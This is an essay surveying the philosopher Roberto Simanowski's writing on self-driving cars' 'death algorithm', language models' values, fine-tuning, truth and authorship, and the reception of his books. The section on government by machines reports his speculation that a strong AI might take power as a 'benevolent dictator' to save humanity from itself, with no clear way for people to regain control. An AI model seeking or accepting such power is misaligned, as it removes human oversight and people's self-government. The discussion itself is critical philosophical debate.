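Simanowski doesn't want to let manufacturers decide whom a car should protect. One reason is clear from a question John Gilbey (2019) raises in his *Times Higher Education* review, *The Death Algorithm and Other Digital Dilemmas, by Roberto Simanowski*: would you buy a car that gave an unknown pedestrian a better chance of survival than your own family? If most people would not, manufacturers have a commercial reason to protect their customers at the expense of everyone else. In a passage that Portela quotes, Simanowski calls for what he terms the ethicization of technology. It starts with public debate, where people negotiate their values and ideas of civilisation, and ends in legal regulation, which guarantees the result.

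The order makes sense for most technologies, but for the self-driving car it runs into a problem that Simanowski himself describes in 2020. The German constitution already settles part of the question. If the public decided that cars should spare children first, a law requiring this would violate the principle that dignity is inviolable. The public can therefore choose only among rules that don't rank people, unless it gives up that principle. Simanowski evidently expected the principle to suffer. In the title of a 2021 chapter for a law volume, included in his list *Bücher / Aufsätze*, he calls the impossibility of weighing human dignity a victim of artificial intelligence.

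Both reviewers of the English collection liked it. Gilbey, who teaches computer science and writes science fiction, found the language "aggressive and untamed" and compared it to Kurt Vonnegut's. Portela called Simanowski lucid and eloquent and recommended the book to policymakers and engineers. He also noted that its tone is polemical and that it occasionally relies on anecdotes, such as Simanowski's encounters with Uber drivers in Rio de Janeiro and Hong Kong.

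### Government by machines

In *Todesalgorithmus*, Simanowski calls the car a test drive for a society in which AI takes the wheel. His argument for taking this possibility seriously begins with climate change. Some people hope to solve it with better technology and a carbon tax at the border, while others think that everyone will have to live differently and give up economic growth. The second course is unlikely to succeed because people put themselves before others and the present before the future, and democracy makes this worse. Humanity may therefore be unable to secure its own survival. A strong AI, one with general intelligence rather than a single skill, might manage it if people put it in charge as a "concerned nanny or benevolent dictator". Unlike the machines in science fiction, which usually seize power to enslave or destroy humanity, this AI would take power to save people from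 themselves.

Simanowski describes letting machines decide for us as a return to paradise. In the Bible, human beings leave paradise after they learn to tell good from evil. If a machine decides for them, they no longer have to choose and can no longer choose wrongly. He sees small beginnings of this in apps that plan a route and algorithms that suggest a partner. He also draws on G. W. F. Hegel, who thought that reason advances through history by means of people pursuing their own aims. On this view, the inventors of Silicon Valley are the managing directors of Hegel's "world spirit" and bring about a change far larger than they intend.

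The self-driving car is a poor test for this society in one respect. It forces people to make a decision they used to leave to reflex, while the benevolent dictator would relieve them of decisions. The two cases would match only if the machines eventually wrote their own rules, as Simanowski imagines they might. The transfer of power is also a problem, because voters who won't accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the climate would have to appoint a ruler that would impose one. They might do so as a smoker might ask a friend to hide the cigarettes, but the friend can give the cigarettes back, and it is unclear whether the voters could ever recover their power.

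Simanowski neither recommends the handover nor rejects it. He writes in the preface that whether such a paradise would be desirable depends on what one takes the meaning of life to be, and on how much autonomy belongs to it. He adds that neither technology nor politics is ready for it. His wording is not quite neutral, since he calls the handover humanity's "self-disempowerment". The publisher goes further and describes the promise as "dystopian". The philosopher Barbara Bleisch asked him whether the idea was just a game, at a public discussion reported by Philosophicum Lech (2021), the Austrian symposium that awards the Tractatus. He preferred to call it "philosophical speculation", which he said can show what is coming if weak AI develops into strong AI.

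Simanowski received the 25,000-euro Tractatus prize on 25 September 2020 at a small ceremony, because the pandemic had forced the organisers to postpone the symposium. In the announcement, Philosophicum Lech's *PM Preisträger des Tractatus 2020* (2020), the juror Thomas Vašek praises him for speculating about humanity's loss of power without uncritical enthusiasm for technology or apocalyptic pessimism. He calls the essay "an intellectual provocation in the best sense". The critics quoted in the announcement are all favourable. Matthias Dusini of the Viennese weekly *Falter* was glad that Simanowski did not repeat the usual complaint that machines alienate people from their true needs. Vera Linß of Deutschlandfunk thought that by taking the use of AI to its extreme he might indirectly provoke the critical debate about technology that he had always wanted.

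In *literaturkritik.de*, Simon Scharf praised the book as a potpourri of ideas between criticism and a vision of the future. Simanowski invites this reading in the preface, where he says that he is practising "vagabond thinking", which is meant to stimulate rather than to be consistent, and that he would rather be heard than be right.

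## Work on language models since 2020

In October 2020, a month after receiving the Tractatus prize, Simanowski began a fellowship at Temporal Communities, a literary research cluster at the Free University of Berlin. He worked there on photography and authorship until April 2021. Part of the project concerned data art, which turns data found online into images or objects, often without adding the artist's own view. He also studied art that does the opposite and secretly adds a personal view to a record of reality. For example, when a nearby camera flashes, Julius von Bismarck's *Image Fulgurator* very briefly projects a picture onto whatever the camera is pointing at. People who photographed the portrait of Mao in Tiananmen Square found René Magritte's dove on it in their pictures.

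Simanowski had already recommended arguing over poetry as a remedy for populism. He now asked whether interpreting art can still counteract political division when nobody intended what the work expresses. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, this question applied to ordinary text and not only to experimental art.

### Two early essays on ChatGPT

Simanowski's early essays on ChatGPT are mainly about values. In *ChatGPT und algorithmischer Kolonialismus*, written for the German civil rights organisation Humanistische Union, he observes that technology has always exported culture. The car exports individual travel, and a car driven by AI also exports a style of driving. Similarly, a chatbot spreads both a new way of writing and particular opinions.

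His main example comes from a 2022 study by Rebecca Johnson, Giada Pistilli and colleagues, *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*. They had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, summarise a text proposing stricter gun laws in Australia. The summary warned of an attack on the right to self-defence and advised Australians to ask their members of parliament to object. Simanowski blames the training data, which came mostly from the United States, where the constitution protects gun ownership.

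He took the argument further in *Narrative der Weltbeglückung* (2023), an essay in the June issue of the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*. Simanowski argues that a language model has an outlook built in, whereas the outlook of a printed text depends on its author. He was replying to the many people who then compared language models to the printing press. In his account, a model follows the majority in its training data unless developers correct it, and to correct it someone has to choose the values. He compares this to the death algorithm, which also requires people to choose in advance.

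Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, suggested that users could give a model their own values. Simanowski thinks this would be the ultimate filter bubble. Altman also imagined a collective decision on values, comparable to the American constitution, but Simanowski considers agreement very unlikely even within one country.

Developers relied partly on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Simanowski objects that the raters give no reasons, so the majority decides rather than the better argument. He calls this the "mathematisation" of ethics, meaning that counting what people approve of replaces arguing about what they should approve of. *Sprachmaschinen* has a section on "mathematical ethics".

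Simanowski's comparison with an election is only partly right, because a chatbot's values are not simply the result of counting votes. He had in mind millions of users rating answers, but companies also paid raters to follow written guidelines. Whoever wrote those guidelines had more influence than a majority of the raters, which makes his question about who decides more urgent.

In May and June 2024, Simanowski was a guest of a research project on poetry in the digital age. Universität Hamburg announced that he would continue at Harvard in the autumn and that he was working on two books. One, titled "Poetry of Double Coding", was about revolt and consent in computer-generated texts. The other was about language models as a technique of cultural struggle, a subject that takes up much of the third chapter of *Sprachmaschinen*.

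### The prevention librarian

In *Sprachmaschinen* (October 2025), Simanowski starts from the philosopher Martin Heidegger's description of language as "the house of being". He argues that if people understand the world through language, a machine that changes language also changes how they understand the world. He also distinguishes a machine that writes what its user types from one that writes what it "thinks" itself. The media scholar Christian Filk treats this as the book's central claim in a long review, *Die Sprachmaschine als kulturstiftendes Medium* (2026).

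In the introduction, Simanowski describes looking for a book in a library. On the way to the shelf he sees the spines of other books, pulls some out, gets absorbed in a few and borrows more than he came for. He compares this to following links on the internet, where different pages offer different views and may suggest a better question. He likens a chatbot to a librarian who knows every book by heart, stands in front of the shelf and answers the question herself. He calls her the *Verhinderungsbibliothekarin*, the "prevention librarian". Her answer may be balanced, but the visitor never learns how another librarian, or the visitor himself, would have weighed the same books.

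Simanowski admits that someone always chose the library's books and that Google ranks its links partly for commercial reasons. He worries instead about the loss of a skill, since chatbots even suggest the next question and a curious user only has to click on it. He also describes an app that takes about five minutes to write a readable 7,000-word essay, with references, on the values of language models and the culture war, which is very nearly the subject of his own book.

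The comparison makes the library look somewhat better than it was, since many visitors just took home the first suitable book. A chatbot's user can also ask for opposing views and read the sources, but this takes time, and Simanowski argues that few people will spend a day on five articles if they can get the gist in an hour.

### Authorship and the world text

The first chapter is about who is speaking when a language machine writes. Simanowski had asked ChatGPT this question for his essay on colonialism. It answered that its text could count as a collective work, since many people had written the data. He found the idea interesting, but wanted to know who these people were and whether anyone could cite them. In his earlier work on digital art, he had looked for the artist behind the program. That approach doesn't work for a language model, because it has far too many authors and none of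 them intended the particular text it produces.

Goethe used the term "world literature" for an exchange between the literatures of different peoples. Simanowski expects their differences to disappear, and calls the language machine a melting pot that turns world literature into a single "world text" (*Welttext*). He also contrasts human speech with that of an AI that has never loved or drunk wine with friends. Filk objects that this contrast ties meaning too closely to experience. For philosophers such as Jacques Derrida and Judith Butler, words get their meaning from being repeated and from differing from other words, which does not require a speaker with a body.

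Filk also thinks that Simanowski may overestimate how uniform writing will become, because people adapt a technology to their own purposes, for instance by training local models or writing prompts that steer a model away from its usual output. Simanowski partly agrees. In the *Blätter* essay he expected standardisation only where models use the same data and nobody introduces variety from outside, for example with clever prompts. In the colonialism essay he also explained a model's "temperature", a setting that makes its choice of words more predictable or more surprising, and proposed using it in class to contrast the mainstream with innovation.

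The world text is a prediction about what people write, so the similarity of chatbot answers alone can't confirm it. A proper test would compare writers from several cultures, with and without a model, over several years. Filk asks for such research. Simanowski cites an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, but it concerns people's opinions, which could converge even if their writing remained very different.

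Simanowski's own account also contains a difficulty, because if every political camp gets its own model, there could be several competing world texts. These might share a smooth style while disagreeing about almost everything. In 2023 he described right-wing groups in the United States building chatbots against what they called liberal propaganda, and Chinese chatbots that had to reflect socialist values.

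### Truth as frequency

A heading in the second chapter of *Sprachmaschinen*, "Calculation Errors", plays on Heinrich von Kleist's essay about how thoughts gradually take shape while one is speaking. Simanowski's heading, listed in the table of contents on Schweitzer Online, replaces thoughts with texts and speaking with a machine's calculating. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. He concludes that it replaces the question of what is true with that of what is probable. Since probability depends on frequency, "true" comes to mean whatever most people think about the world.

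Filk distinguishes this from Jürgen Habermas's consensus theory, in which people reach agreement by giving reasons. He also asks whether human truth is so different, because sociologists of science have shown how much facts depend on institutions and power. Simanowski could reply that people can question their assumptions, but Filk thinks this reply would depend on a disputed idea of human autonomy.

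A more practical problem is that predicting text is different from counting opinions. The most likely continuation depends on the context, so a model can learn both a popular error from forums and its correction from textbooks. Many models are then trained further on mathematical problems with known answers or on writing programs that must pass a test. This training rewards a correct result, however unusual it is. Filk complains that Simanowski hardly distinguishes between models and training methods, and thinks this acceptable in a philosophical book but risky in teaching. Here it affects the philosophy too, because the claim about truth fits text prediction much better than it fits the later training.

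Mathematics provides the clearest counterexample. By 2026 language models had proved statements that nobody had proved before, and proof-checking software had confirmed proofs of this kind. These proofs can't have been the majority view in the training data, because nobody had written them yet. The software tests every step, regardless of how many people believe the conclusion.

Outside mathematics, the same kind of model may produce a false date or book title when it lacks the right one. In 2023 Simanowski expected such "hallucinations" to disappear soon, but models in 2026 still often produce wrong guesses instead of the answer "I don't know". These errors support his view that a plausible sentence can take the place of a true one, but they do not show that the majority decides, because there may be no majority opinion on an obscure fact. His argument is strongest for moral and political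 questions, where no software can check the answer.

He also warns of *Inzest-KI* ("incest AI"). As more text on the internet comes from language models, later models will learn more and more from the output of earlier ones, and their quality may collapse. Training on checked answers offers some protection in mathematics and programming, but much less in subjects where people have to judge the quality of a text.

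### Whose values?

The third chapter, "Value Export", deals with fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model answers. Simanowski calls it a "second upbringing" (*Zweiterziehung*) because it follows the model's first education by its training data. In 2023 he tried to get ChatGPT to list insulting names for Germans. It refused because it was meant to be respectful, even after he said he needed the list for a critical study of national prejudice. The refusal reflected someone's decision that a chatbot should not repeat such words, rather than how often they occur in the data.

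Some researchers want training data to match the actual population, since young white men are overrepresented online. Others want to give more weight to groups that have had little say. Simanowski compares this second approach to a quota and says it represents the world as it should be according to a particular theory. A society can debate such a theory, but a global chatbot also applies it in places that took no part in the debate. Simanowski calls this "cultural imperialism by means of AI", though he does not claim that leaving the data alone would be neutral.

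Filk thinks this accusation itself comes from a Western perspective. He finds the views of people in the Global South missing and asks whether they have other models and other criticisms. In the colonialism essay, Simanowski does cite a 2022 manifesto against the erasure of non-Western forms of knowledge, and the third chapter of the book has a section called "Africa's Gifts". But a manifesto is a statement of principles and can't replace evidence of how people in Lagos or Jakarta use a chatbot and whether they feel that it imposes anything on them.

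### Disempowerment and the progress trap

The fourth chapter's title, *Entmündigungsschichten*, means "layers of disempowerment". *Entmündigung* was once the German legal term for declaring adults incapable of managing their own affairs. Simanowski uses it for a gradual process without any such declaration, in which people hand over reading, writing, thinking and deciding because the machine offers help so readily. One section heading uses the artist Jenny Holzer's line "Protect me from what I want".

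He had explained the loss in the *Blätter* essay. Writers discover while writing how their information and opinions fit together, and sometimes reach a new insight. If a model writes the text, they become readers of a synthesis that is not their own. He compared this to the pocket calculator, which does not improve mental arithmetic. But he left open whether people would think less well, which he said depended on how much they delegated and how readily they followed the model's suggestions. He also granted that a good prompt could sharpen and inspire their thinking.

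Filk considers the book one-sided on this point. AI can make texts accessible to people with disabilities, translate for people who don't know a language well, and give marginalised groups access to knowledge. Simanowski knew at least some of these arguments. In 2023 he mentioned migrants with imperfect English and poor families who could now afford a tutor, but he presented both as part of the industry's sales pitch. A benefit can still be real when a company advertises it, and a chatbot may empower someone who could not previously write a formal letter to the authorities.

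In the last chapter, "Progress Trap", Simanowski argues that the language machine was inevitable. People keep building "because we can", not because they should. As in *Todesalgorithmus*, he draws on Hegel's "world spirit". Filk's most serious objection is that criticism seems pointless if the development is inevitable, yet Simanowski asks for it.

His best answer is in the colonialism essay, where he says that the technology cannot be undone, so people must learn to use it critically. On this view, the arrival of language models could be inevitable while their effects are still undecided. That would save his case for education, but it does not fit with a view he expressed in 2023, when he found it understandable that the European Parliament wanted to classify such models as high-risk and make companies disclose their training data. Such rules only make sense if politics can change how the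 technology develops.

### Philosophical media literacy

Simanowski's remedy is "philosophical media literacy", which involves examining the language machine as well as knowing how to use it. He proposes that users first ask a model about a subject, then ask both the model and themselves why it answered as it did and what changes when they vary the prompt. In one exercise from the book, pupils put the same question about abortion or assisted dying to several models and compare the values in the answers.

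A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of how the answer was produced, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe that process. Pupils can learn more by changing the prompt, which doesn't require understanding the mathematics. If the model's recommendation changes when only the nationality of the person in the question changes, they have found an influence that may be missing from the model's explanation.

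In further exercises from the colonialism essay, pupils look for vague passages, contradictions and platitudes in a chatbot's essay, or have the chatbot write about itself from the perspective of critical theory in the style of Edgar Allan Poe. Simanowski criticizes teachers who are proud of rejecting the technology and attributes their rejection to technophobia and laziness. He is more favourable here to digital media in the classroom than his later call for less education "with" them might suggest, although here too pupils use the chatbot mainly to study it.

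Filk praises the exercises as concrete and feasible, but doubts that the whole programme would work in crowded, underfunded classrooms. Simanowski himself quotes a *New York Times* headline, "Thinking Is Becoming a Luxury Good". If critical reflection takes leisure and a good education, his remedy could mainly help people who already have both.

### Reception

The book sold well, and the German detectives' association (BDK) listed a fifth edition by January 2026, three months after publication. BDK's *Sprachmaschinen* (2026), a short notice, recommends the book to investigators because AI can make distorted information look plausible and so affect their judgement. It also mentions "certain redundancies" in the book.

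In 2026 the jury of the German Non-Fiction Prize (2026) considered 239 books from 132 publishers and shortlisted eight, including *Sprachmaschinen*. In its statement on the book, the jury praised Simanowski's expertise, wit and philosophical depth, and called AI a philosophical project that compels people to rethink themselves. The jury's spokesperson, the bookseller Pascal Mathéus, said that clear language had become a value in itself amid a flood of artificial text. On 8 June the prize went to Konstantin Richter for *Dreihundert Männer* ("Three Hundred Men"), a history of corporate Germany (Börsenverein des Deutschen Buchhandels, 2026).

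Four days later Simanowski took part in a long evening on AI at the Cologne philosophy festival. Mühlhoff's *At phil.COLOGNE 2026* (2026) lists the other speakers, who included Markus Gabriel, a German philosopher with a much more hopeful view of AI. The *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* headlined Christian Bos's report (2026) with the words "Kant was an imbecile" and the news that Gabriel wanted to leave moral questions to AI.

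Gabriel's position is more moderate than the headline. phil.COLOGNE's announcement of his own event, *Ethical Intelligence*, describes AI agents that understand a society's values and support people morally as well as technically. In a newspaper article that January, Gabriel (2026) wrote that he preferred to speak of "ethical AI" rather than the ethics of AI, because such systems could help put ethics into practice. He agrees with Simanowski that AI is not neutral. At an earlier festival discussion, reported in Das Goetheanum's *We Do Not Know*, he explained that neural networks find patterns in human behaviour and reinforce them.

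Gabriel and Simanowski therefore start from much the same fact, but Gabriel hopes that a machine that detects people's values can help them improve, while Simanowski fears that it will turn the most common values into a standard. In 2023 Simanowski had dismissed a related proposal, to let AI work out which system of values would benefit humanity most, by saying that nobody could wait for the result. His criticism of mathematical ethics is a better reply to Gabriel. Patterns in people's behaviour show what they approve of, but they still need an argument to decide whether they are right to approve of it.

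Friedrich-Schiller-Universität Jena, where Simanowski had once studied, announced a lecture by him for 12 November 2026 on the "new pact with the devil" and its *Allmählichkeitsschäden*, an insurance term for harm that builds up unnoticed, such as damp spreading through a wall. According to the announcement, he would describe a "fourfold loss of sovereignty" through AI and explain why people must protect themselves above all from themselves. Six years earlier, in *Todesalgorithmus*, he had imagined an AI taking power to protect people from themselves.
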